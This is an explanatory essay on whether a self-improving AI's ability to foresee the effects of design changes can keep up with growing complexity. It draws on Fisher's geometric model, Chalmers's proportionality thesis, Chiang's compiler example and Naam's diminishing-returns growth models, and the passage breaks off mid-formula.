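# Does a self-improving AI's foresight grow as fast as its own complexity?

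## What it means for a designer's foresight to keep up

A self-improving AI designs its own next version, either alone or by doing most of the work in a research effort. That successor may then design another, and so on. How far the series can go depends on computing power, data, money and foresight, which is the ability to predict what a change to a design will do before making it.

Foresight matters because capable things tend to be complex. The complexity of a design is how many parts it has and how many of them a single change can affect. Evolution changes organisms blindly, and in a simple model from biology, blind changes become less likely to help as the organism grows more complex. An engineer avoids much of this problem by working out beforehand which changes will help, but only while the engineer's understanding keeps up with the design. In a self-improving AI, the designer improves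 along with the design, but whether it improves enough to keep up is an open question.

### Why blind change gets harder

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, sketched the model in about a page of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). He compared an organism to a microscope with many knobs. Turning one knob at random has a fair chance of sharpening the image, but turning dozens at random all at once has almost none, because the bad turns outweigh the good ones.

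The geometric version treats an organism as a point in a space of n dimensions, one for each independent trait. The optimum, where every trait has its best value, is another point at a distance d. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up nearer the optimum. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, calls n the organism's "phenotypic complexity", meaning the number of independent traits that it exposes to natural selection in a given environment.

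When n is large, the chance that a random change helps is about

1 − Φ(x), with x = r√n / 2d

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a reading group at Ghent University, shows where x comes from. A step of length r, at an angle θ to the direction of the optimum, brings the organism closer by about r cos θ − r²/2d. The quantity r cos θ is the part of the step that points the right way. The quantity r²/2d is a loss that every step suffers, because moving sideways leads away from the optimum. In a space of many dimensions nearly every direction is nearly sideways, so cos θ is typically only about 1/√n in size, and it is as often negative as positive. The useful part of the step therefore shrinks as n grows while the loss stays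 the same, and x is the ratio of the two.

Suppose each change is a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum. With three traits, Fisher's exact formula for three dimensions gives a 0.475 chance of improvement. The table covers larger numbers of traits. Its last column uses a result by the geneticist H. Allen Orr, explained below.

| Traits (n) | x | Chance that a change helps | Average tries per helpful change | Speed of adaptation (n = 100 counts as 1) |
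|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.16 | 6 | about 1/11 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.02 | 44 | about 1/580 |

As the step size r shrinks towards zero, the chance of improvement rises towards one half, however many traits there are. Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small changes. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, recounts how the geneticist Motoo Kimura corrected him in 1983. A new mutation starts in one individual and can disappear by chance even if it is useful, and the smaller its benefit, the more likely that is. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation.

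Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, combined these pieces to calculate how fast a population adapts. He found that the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits, a much steeper decline than Fisher's analysis had suggested. In the Ghent notes' version of his derivation, each mutation shrinks the distance d to the optimum at a rate of about (2r²/n) · M(x) · d, where M(x) falls as x rises. More traits therefore slow adaptation both through the division by n and by raising x. A more complex organism gets fewer helpful mutations, a smaller share of those spread because each brings less benefit, and those that do spread move it a shorter distance toward the optimum. Adaptation would still slow if mutations always came in the best size, because that size shrinks as n grows and the maximum rate falls with it.

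The model makes simplifying assumptions, including that every mutation affects every trait. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that complexity hinders adaptation less when organisms are modular, so that a mutation affects only some traits. Experiments partly support the model. Tenaillon describes a 1999 experiment in which Burch and Chao took a virus weakened by a harmful mutation and found that small populations of it could recover through many small helpful mutations. This fits Fisher's claim about the size of steps, but it doesn't test how the odds change with n, which is the part that carries over to design.

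### What foresight adds

A designer uses foresight to choose a direction. An engineer who fits a heavier engine knows that the frame must be stronger, and changes both together. In Fisher's picture, a designer with perfect foresight would aim every step straight at the optimum, and the number of traits would make no difference. Real designers predict only some effects of a change, so the odds that it helps depend on how many they miss, a number written as u, for unforeseen side effects, in some formal models.

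This gives an argument for why design, too, might slow down:

1. A change made without foresight is less likely to help the more complex the design is.
2. A designer escapes this cost only as far as the designer can foresee what a change will do.
3. As a design grows, a change can affect more of its parts, so there is more to foresee.
4. A designer whose abilities stay fixed can foresee only so much.
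5. So a design that keeps growing will at some point overtake a fixed designer, whose changes will from then on fail more and more often, as random ones do.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but engineers try to make one of them false by dividing a design into modules with narrow connections. A programmer can then replace a sorting routine without knowing the rest of the program. To the extent that this works, a design can grow without any single change having more effects. It rarely works completely, and a change to something that everything else depends on, such as an AI model's training method, can alter behaviour everywhere.

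The premise that the designer stays fixed is also weaker than it looks. Human brains have changed very little since the first steam engines, yet people now build machines with millions of parts by using teams, drawings, computers and written theory. If "the designer" means the whole organisation with its tools, designers have long been growing along with their designs.

### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's answer

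The best-known similar argument is about understanding the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that a "singularity", a point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, would come around 2045. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, since someone would also have to write the software, which would require a scientifically deep understanding of cognition.

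They thought this understanding would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake, in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system more deeply. Their main example was the brain. They wrote that evolution has shaped each of its circuits separately, whereas the transistors in a memory chip are identical, and that researchers find more variation the closer they look. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a summary of the essay, repeats their example of a bird, where a complete diagram of the parts does not show how they work together in flight.

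Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on his economics blog, suggests that the idea applies beyond the brain, to cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that knowledge sometimes gets simpler, and that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody knew was there. Both have a point, and the disagreement matters because a good theory lets foresight grow without a matching growth in effort, though nobody can guarantee that the next one will arrive when a designer needs it.

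The essay is weak evidence about dates. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), which lays out the argument step by step, concludes that Allen gave too little support for his claims about the pace of brain science and AI for anyone to evaluate them. Later progress also counts against the premise that the software must wait for a theory of cognition. The most capable AI systems since the essay have come from training large networks on data, while the theory is still missing.

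*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) answered Allen and Greaves within a week or so, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves had written that laws of technological progress hold only until they stop holding. Kurzweil countered that when one technology runs out, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure for a replacement grows. In the reply that bears on foresight, he argued that the brain cannot hold more design information than the genome that builds it, so its circuits cannot each have their own design and must consist largely of repeated patterns.

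In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, Kurzweil had already estimated that the human genome takes up 800 million bytes, of which 23 million are useful once the repetitions are removed, and that these specify a brain with 100 trillion connections. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he put the useful part at 30 to 100 million bytes and concluded that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself.

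If much of the brain is repetition, someone who understands one of the repeated patterns understands a great deal, and the complexity brake is weaker than Allen and Greaves supposed. But the size of the genome does not show how hard it is to foresee the effect of a change, because a short recipe can have results that nobody can predict by reading it. Kurzweil himself granted that the translation from genome to brain "is not straightforward".

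### Three senses of complexity

Kurzweil and his critics were partly talking past each other, because "complexity" has several meanings that can come apart.

*Complexity of a design* means, as before, the number of parts and how many of them one change can affect. It is hard to measure. Counting genes does not work for organisms, for instance. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* points out that the multicellular alga *Volvox carteri* has the same number of genes as a single-celled relative. There is no agreed count for software or AI models either, so claims that a design has become twice as complex are usually imprecise.

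*Computational complexity* is how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem, and how fast that amount grows with the size of the problem. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible line of play could be short and easy to modify, but it would take far too long to choose its first move.

*Algorithmic complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Kurzweil measured something close to this with his compressed genome. A page of random digits has very high algorithmic complexity because nothing shorter than the page itself can specify it, yet anyone can predict that changing one digit will not affect the others. The brain has a fairly short specification, but its vast number of interacting parts makes the effects of a change hard to predict.

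The numbered argument is about the complexity of a design, so a small genome or a short training program for an AI model does not refute it.

### What a designer needs to know

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected Allen and Greaves's assumption that a builder must understand the whole of what is built. He argued that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand, and that they will one day be able to do this with brains if scanning keeps improving. His argument depends on the scans capturing how a brain works over time as well as its structure, and he expected that they would. But a faithful copy of a brain is only as good as the original, and anyone who wants to improve it still has to find out which changes would help.

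Foresight means predicting what a particular change to a system will do. This takes much less understanding than explaining how all the parts produce the system's behaviour, and a designer can improve the system without a full explanation. A mechanic can know that a wider pipe will cool an engine better without being able to explain combustion. Foresight can be good in one part of a design and poor in another.

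*Recognising a good result* requires even less. Someone who can tell a better version from a worse one can make random changes, test each and keep those that work. Natural selection works roughly this way, and some computer programs have improved themselves like this without any understanding of why their changes helped. So the claim that only foresight lets a designer escape the cost of complexity needs qualifying, because testing can replace foresight, up to a point, when it takes few resources.

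Fisher's formula gives an idea of where that point lies. A designer who tests random changes of a fixed size needs about 3 tries for each success at 100 traits and 44 at 1,600. Both are practical if a test takes a minute. At 6,400 traits, the designer needs more than 30,000 tries. Smaller changes succeed more often but gain less. If the number of traits grows fourfold and the designer halves the size of each change, the chance of success stays the same, but the average success is worth a quarter as much. Tests can also miss some faults, such as those that appear only after months of use.

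Modest foresight works well when combined with good testing. A designer whose guesses are right one time in ten, but who can check each guess easily, may do better than one who is usually right but cannot check.

### When the designer grows too

The numbered argument is about a fixed designer, but a self-improving AI changes with each version. Each version designs the next, so if a successor is harder to understand, it is also better at understanding designs when it creates the version after it. The obvious reply is that the designer will never fall behind, because it improves along with the design.

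The reply undercuts the argument that the designer must be overtaken, but it doesn't show that the designer keeps up. That depends on how fast the things to foresee multiply from one version to the next, and how fast the designer's ability to foresee them improves. Suppose a change to the first version has 100 effects that matter, of which the designer foresees 90, and the number of effects doubles with each version. If the number the designer can foresee grows only 1.8-fold each time, it foresees about 31% of the effects after ten more versions. If that number grows 2.2-fold, it foresees all of them after two more.

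If the number of effects a change has and the number the designer foresees both double with each version, the designer still foresees 90% after ten versions, but it misses 10,240 of a change's 102,400 effects, up from 10 of 100. Whether that counts as keeping up depends on how the missed effects combine. If each does a small, separate harm that a test can catch, foreseeing a constant share may be good enough. If they combine as traits do in Fisher's model, where the odds that a change helps depend on how many traits it alters blindly, the designer must foresee a rising share to keep those odds from falling.

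The designer is also always one version behind the system it designs. And a cleverer system won't necessarily improve most at predicting what a change to its own training will do. It might become far better at mathematics or writing code and only slightly better at this. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The designer's growth rate depends largely on whether that thesis is true.

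## The argument that smarter systems design better ones

Chalmers's thesis grew out of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

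A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines, because that is an intellectual activity. But this doesn't determine how much better each later machine will be than the one before it. If the second improves on the first by a lot, the third on the second by a little and the fourth on the third by almost nothing, each machine has designed a better one, but the series still levels off.

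### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

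1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes an exception for "defeaters", which are disasters, shortages or decisions that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. For the first premise, he argues that people could copy the workings of a brain in a computer, and that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought. For the second, he argues that people will probably reach AI by a method they can easily extend, such as a learning algorithm they can keep improving.

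The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and he uses the difference in their intelligence, δ, as the standard for a significant improvement. Suppose every system that significantly surpasses its creator can also create something that significantly surpasses anything its creator could have made. Then AI₁ can create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on up to AI++. This assumption is the proportionality thesis, and nearly everything else in this part of the argument is definition or logic.

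### The formal version

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that works for any capacity that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. G is a system's level of this capacity, and G′ is the highest G among the systems it can create. If a programmer with a G of 100 could at best create a program with a G of 110, the programmer's G′ is 110.

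G "strictly tracks" G′ if, for any two systems a and b where a has the higher G,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Under strict tracking, a system that is 10% better at programming can create systems that are at least 10% better at programming. Chalmers calls a capacity G self-amplifying, relative to a given designer, if that designer can create a system with a higher G than its own and strict tracking holds for all later systems in the line.

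The explosion then follows by induction. Let people be AI₀, and suppose they create AI₁, whose G is δ times theirs (δ is now a ratio). By strict tracking, the best system AI₁ can create has at least δ times the G of the best system people can create. People can create AI₁, so AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same step applies to each later system, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

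If each generation gains 10%, δ is 1.1, and G grows 2.6-fold in 10 generations and about 11-fold in 25. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations (log 100 / log 1.1 = 48.3, rounded up), and a thousandfold increase takes 73.

Programming ability might explode without other abilities improving much. So Chalmers adds a further capacity H, something people care about, such as the ability to do science. He assumes that a large enough increase in G will always produce any given level of H. This is weaker than assuming that H grows in step with G, since H may lag far behind.

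The result also depends on the scale. If people score 100 and successive generations of machines score 110, 121, 133 and so on, each generation gains 10%. The logarithms of those scores are 2, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12, so on a logarithmic scale the first generation gains 2.1% and the fiftieth only 1.0%. Strict tracking then fails, although the machines are the same. Chalmers acknowledges this problem and restricts the argument to measures that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence. Those judgements are a rough guide even for people, and there is no agreed scale that defines what "10% more intelligent" means for a machine.

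### What the thesis takes for granted about foresight

G′ concerns the best successor a system has the capacity to create. In a footnote, Chalmers explains that someone with a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. So a design that the system could never find or recognise doesn't count towards G′, however good it is. Any foresight or testing the system needs is already part of the capacity.

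Suppose version 12 of an AI system is a 10% better programmer than version 11, but its design has become so tangled that the system can no longer predict the effects of changing it. The best successor it can design may then be hardly better than version 12. Strict tracking fails between versions 11 and 12, and the induction stops there. Anyone who accepts the thesis accepts that this won't happen, either because foresight keeps up with the design's complexity or because the designer doesn't need foresight. Chalmers doesn't argue for either possibility.

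Chalmers comes close to the question of foresight when he discusses local maxima, designs that no small change can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. He thinks a designer is unlikely to get stuck at one because the space of possible minds has so many dimensions, and therefore so many paths through it. But in Fisher's model, more dimensions make a random step less likely to help. Both can be true, since a path to a better design may almost always exist and still be very hard to find by chance. Chalmers adds that a designer need not move in small steps, because it can use "hill-leaping", seeing a promising region some distance away and jumping to it. Seeing that a distant design would be better takes foresight, so this reply works only for a designer that already has enough of it.

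Chalmers addresses the need for understanding more directly in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on the original article. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people could not design anything more intelligent than themselves without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of cognition. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain by brute force and learn how it works later, by experimenting on the copy. He added that they could also use artificial evolution or machine learning, which need not follow the route that produced human intelligence.

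This is a good answer to the demand for complete self-knowledge, which foresight doesn't require anyway. But his examples are ways of reaching human-level AI, and they don't show that a much later version could keep improving itself by the same means. Trial and error can replace foresight only while the number of tries stays manageable, and in Fisher's model that number rises steeply with complexity.

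A rising number of attempts could also slow an explosion without making the thesis false. A designer that needs 44 attempts to find an improvement, where 3 used to be enough, may still be able to create the same successor, in which case G′ is unchanged and each generation just takes longer. Chalmers expects later generations to come quickly because machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. Faster hardware shortens each attempt but doesn't change how many are needed.

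### Chalmers's obstacles and the comparison with Turing

Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles", which are ways in which a self-amplifying capacity might fail to exist:

- *Limits in intelligence space.* Human beings may already be at or near the highest level of intelligence that is possible.
- *Failure of takeoff.* Higher levels may exist, but people may be unable to create a system more intelligent than themselves.
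- *Diminishing returns.* People may be able to create such a system, but later gains may shrink, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on.

He thinks people are unlikely to be near the limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. He argues against a failure of takeoff by pointing to human programming ability and to the prospect of copying brains and then improving the copies. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the three. In his example, gains halve with every generation and add up to an improvement of only about 21%.

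These differ from correlation obstacles, where a capacity explodes but the abilities people care about don't grow with it, and from manifestation obstacles, where a defeater prevents systems from using their capacity. Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious, and that the most likely defeaters were motivational, such as a decision not to build the next system.

He replies to the objection about diminishing returns that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, with an average person. He suggests that their design capacity differed by relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

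In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two faults with this argument. The first is that the evidence is "local rather than global". Turing's work shows what extra ability could achieve at a single moment, whereas an intelligence explosion needs large gains to continue through many generations. The second is that the moment was favourable, because computing was new and easy discoveries remained. Thorstad gives evidence from several fields that ideas get harder to find as research goes on.

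Extrapolating from one stretch of a curve can be misleading, as world population shows. Thorstad recounts that it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design capacity as if they were the same. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the Turing example cannot show that extra intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design. Chalmers could reply by speaking only of design capacity, as his formal version allows. But then the example has to show that a small lead in design capacity produces a large lead in the design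 capacity of the thing designed. Thorstad doubts both that Turing's machines had any design capacity and that Turing's lead over an average person was small.

Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. The example is also a poor guide to foresight, because the early computers were far simpler than the people who designed them. A self-improving AI has to design something about as complex as itself, or more so, a problem Turing never faced.

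### The weaker thesis

Chalmers argues that the thesis need only hold for systems with some property φ, provided that any system with φ can create a significantly more intelligent system that also has φ, and that people can create the first AI+ with φ. The thesis can also be limited to a particular size of gain and a certain number of generations, say fewer than 100. At a gain of 10% per generation, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase. So the argument does not require growth to go on forever, or every highly intelligent system to be a good designer.

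The weaker thesis still needs 49 successful generations in a row, and the comparison with Turing covers one at most. Each system must also pass φ on to the next. If φ is modularity, for example, each designer must find a successor that is both 10% better and still modular. If the best designs at some stage are not modular, the designer has to give up either the gain or the modularity that made its changes predictable.

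Suppose instead that φ is being the product of one particular training method. That property is easy to pass on, but the method may run out of improvements. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, rather than a single method to lead all the way from AI to AI++. That is plausible, but it means φ has to cover methods nobody has invented yet, and it is hard to argue that the thesis holds for those.

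Evidence about one class of systems may also be of little use for judging another. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers use "self-improvement" for several processes, such as a model revising its own answers, a model training on data it has generated, and an agent rewriting its own code. A model that only revises its answers remains the same model, so it has not created a successor.

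### Chiang's compiler

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against an intelligence explosion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which *The New Yorker* published in March 2021. One of his examples is the optimising compiler, a program that does improve itself, but only up to a point. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler looks for translations that run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own code.

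Suppose programmers write a new optimising compiler and translate it with an old, crude one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly, because the old one translated it badly. The programmers then use it to translate its own code, and get a second version that produces the same fast programs and runs fast too. If they repeat the process, the third version is identical to the second, because both earlier versions follow the same rules of translation, so to get a better compiler someone has to think of better rules.

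In Chalmers's terms, let G be the speed at which the compiler runs. The second version has a higher G than the first, but the best compiler either can produce is the same, so G′ does not rise with G. Extra speed would help a little if the compiler normally ran out of time while looking for optimisations. Suppose it finds a 10% speed-up in the time allowed. The faster version gets through 10% more of the search and might find 11%, the next might find 11.1%, and the speed-up never exceeds about 11.11%.

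In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a self-optimising compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. Past earnings have raised future earnings once, but growth compounds only if the interest buys more bonds. Yudkowsky tests for compounding by imagining a windfall. If the person regularly invests half of any extra money, the windfall speeds up all later growth. Otherwise, it makes little lasting difference.

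He applied the same test to engineers at the chip maker Intel. He guessed that giving them computers ten years older or newer would change the time between doublings of computing power from 18 months to perhaps 19 or 17, though he admitted that he only partly knew how Intel works. When a reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, he replied that a cluster of older computers could do it, and that this would probably not slow Intel down by much. He contrasted this with engineers whose own minds ran on the chips they designed, so that faster chips would make the engineers themselves faster.

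One way to test whether a system's insight grows is to improve the designer, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether its next design gets better. A compiler that compiles itself may run faster afterward, but it still applies the same rules, so its next design is the same. An AI system could pass if building one version teaches it something that helps it predict which changes will improve the next. It could also pass several times and then fail, for instance if a new kind of design made most of its earlier lessons useless. The compiler shows that self-improvement can stop after one round, but it gives little reason to think that a system able to invent new rules would stop there.

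Chiang also argued against the idea that people can make a system more intelligent without fully understanding it. He thought this implied that brains and programs have hidden "intelligence knobs" that a clever enough person could find. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post replying to him, identifies computing power as one such knob. AI models have improved with more computing power, although nobody understands the resulting networks in detail. This is a fair answer to Chiang, but it doesn't support the proportionality thesis. If a new version is better because its designer had ten times as many chips, the improvement may owe little to the designer's intelligence.

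The post also addresses Chiang's doubt that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's to 350. It suggests raising the IQ one point at a time. Small steps are easier, but they add up to fifty points only if the last is as achievable as the first, which Chiang disputes.

*Until Its Time Comes*, a commentary that mostly agrees with Chiang, describes his view that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. He compares a human-level program running a hundred times faster for a year to an average person locked in a room for a hundred years with one programming task. The comparison illustrates that more time to think doesn't guarantee more insight. It is less convincing for a large group of AI systems that share what they learn, since such a group has some of the advantages of a civilisation.

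### What the form of the argument can settle

At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers an argument modeled on Good's. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought it far from clear that anyone could train a superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and suspected that the brain's limits would bring diminishing returns.

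The two arguments have the same form, so if one is less convincing, the reason must lie in the subject matter. One obvious difference is that a designer can give a machine more memory or a new architecture, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. That makes AI design a better candidate for an intelligence explosion, but how much better is an empirical question.

McDermott pointed out to Chalmers that a series of ever-smaller increases in intelligence can approach a ceiling. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each system in the series must exceed its creator's intelligence by at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but here too they cannot guarantee that a system meeting them will always exist.

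Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument for AI++, and he called it a "mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument's success largely depended on it. If strict tracking holds and nothing interferes, the explosion follows, so anyone who expects no explosion has to say which step fails. Careful definitions cannot settle whether strict tracking holds, because that depends on how G relates to G′ in real designers at many levels of ability. Researchers can assume a relation and calculate what would follow, or measure how well actual systems predict and improve their own designs.

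## Growth models in which each step is harder

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on compound to no more than about 21%. If generation n instead gains 10%/n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the gains also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that scores rise without limit, although the first doubling takes about 620 generations. Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink, which in turn depends on how much extra work each improvement takes and how much extra work the improved system can do.

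### Naam's model

The novelist Ramez Naam argued in two 2014 blog posts that an AI would not become vastly more intelligent overnight by improving itself. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who disagrees, quotes both posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam thought a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1, and that the difficulty might rise with the square or cube of the intelligence, or even exponentially. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, graphed the consequences.

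On the graph, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a system of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Suppose that building a system of intelligence I takes work proportional to I to the power p, the difficulty exponent, and that a system twice as intelligent does twice as much work per generation. A system of intelligence 1 can do the work that intelligence 2 requires, which is 2^p. A system of intelligence I can do I times as much, so the intelligence of its successor, I′, is given by

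I′^p = 2^p × I, or I′ = 2 × I^(1/p)

If p is 1, intelligence doubles with every generation. If p is 2, successive systems reach intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67 but never pass 4, because a system of intelligence 4 can do just enough work to build another of intelligence 4. Naam reported that every nonlinear curve on the graph converged in this way, and he concluded that almost any nonlinear difficulty rules out a runaway.

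The ceiling in this formula depends heavily on p, however. It is 2.83 if p is 3, 8 if p is 1.5, and 2,048 if p is 1.1. In the last case, a designer would not notice the ceiling for a long time.

### Starting again or building on earlier work

The formula makes every generation start from scratch. Each system has to do all the work that its successor requires, including the work that went into building the system itself. Suppose instead that each generation keeps its predecessor's work and adds to it. With p = 2, going from intelligence 1 to intelligence 2 then takes 2² − 1² = 3 units of work. A system of intelligence I does 3I units in a generation and adds them to the I² units already done, so

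I′² = I² + 3I

This second series is simple arithmetic that changes one assumption in Naam's model and keeps the rest. It does not come from Naam or his critics.

| Generation | Each starts from scratch | Each keeps earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 5.72 |
| 10 | 3.995 | 14.05 |

The second series has no ceiling. Its percentage gains still shrink, from 58% to 40% to 30%, but each generation adds nearly 1.5 points, so the systems reach an intelligence of 100 after about 70 generations.

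The outcome depends on whether the model assumes that a system keeps earlier work. A system that starts from scratch must first repeat the work that led to itself. That work grows with the square of its intelligence, while its capacity for work grows only in proportion to its intelligence, so at intelligence 4 the repetition takes up the whole generation. A system that keeps earlier work only has to do the extra work needed to reach its successor, so any amount of effort makes some progress.

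AI development lies between these cases. Companies usually train each new large model from scratch, repeating the training computation, but they keep their code, data, experimental results and what their researchers have learned. Some of this accumulated work goes out of date. If each generation loses a tenth of it, the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of 31. Losing half gives a ceiling of 7, and losing a hundredth gives 301. Any steady loss therefore brings the ceiling back, but if the loss is small, the ceiling may be too high to matter.

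A designer can lose foresight when it switches to a new kind of system. Its accumulated work includes knowledge of how the old kind responds to changes, and much of that knowledge becomes useless if the new kind works differently. A designer that keeps switching to new kinds of design, as Chalmers expected more intelligent systems to do, may therefore be closer to the left-hand column than one would guess from its stock of code and data.

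### Branwen's objections

Branwen's most direct objection, among several, is that the model fixes the amount of computing power. In his view, a system that can acquire more machines can keep improving even as each improvement takes more computation. In the formula, with p = 2 and every generation starting from scratch, intelligence can still double every time if computing power doubles too. The step from 512 to 1,024 then needs 512 times the computing power of the first step. A company might manage that over many years, but an AI confined to a fixed number of chips could not, so Naam's argument works best against a very sudden explosion.

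Naam wrote in the first post that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a system 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen also points out that the AI could simply copy itself and get 100%. Doubled ability increases the size of N² problem a system can solve by a factor of √2, and the 70% seems to come from dividing that factor by 2. Under the definition used for the graph, a system of intelligence 2 builds one of intelligence 2.83, which avoids this mistake.

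Naam supported a high exponent by comparing the design of minds with problems such as simulating molecules, where the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Branwen answers that such results usually apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and that slightly less exact solutions take far less work. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. This is a good reason to distrust an exponent borrowed from mathematics, but it doesn't supply a better one, and neither writer measures how hard it is to design AI.

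Branwen also argues that a series can level off and still change the world. He estimates that the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, in about 94% of games, and so in about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also add up over many decisions. This is a fair point about what a system could do at the ceiling, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is.

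### The returns parameter

Economists usually describe the same process with the returns parameter r, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If earlier work accumulates and output is intelligence in Naam's sense, doubling intelligence takes 2^p times as much cumulative work, so r = 1/p.

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether the system's capacity for work grows faster than the work each doubling requires. Each doubling of output needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and the improved system can do twice as much work in the same time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last.

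| r | Each doubling takes | The eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the one before | 1,024 times as long as the first |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times as long | 4.1 times as long |
| 1 | the same time | the same time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 0.31 times as long |
| 1.89 | 0.72 times as long | 0.04 times as long |

At r = 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, where r is 0.5. Above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their total is finite. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into just over nine years.

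Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before that date, as physicists treat singularities in their equations. He thinks such a model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the growth before some limit takes over.

Ord also shows how the economists' version produces this threshold. The rate at which technology A improves is

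Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

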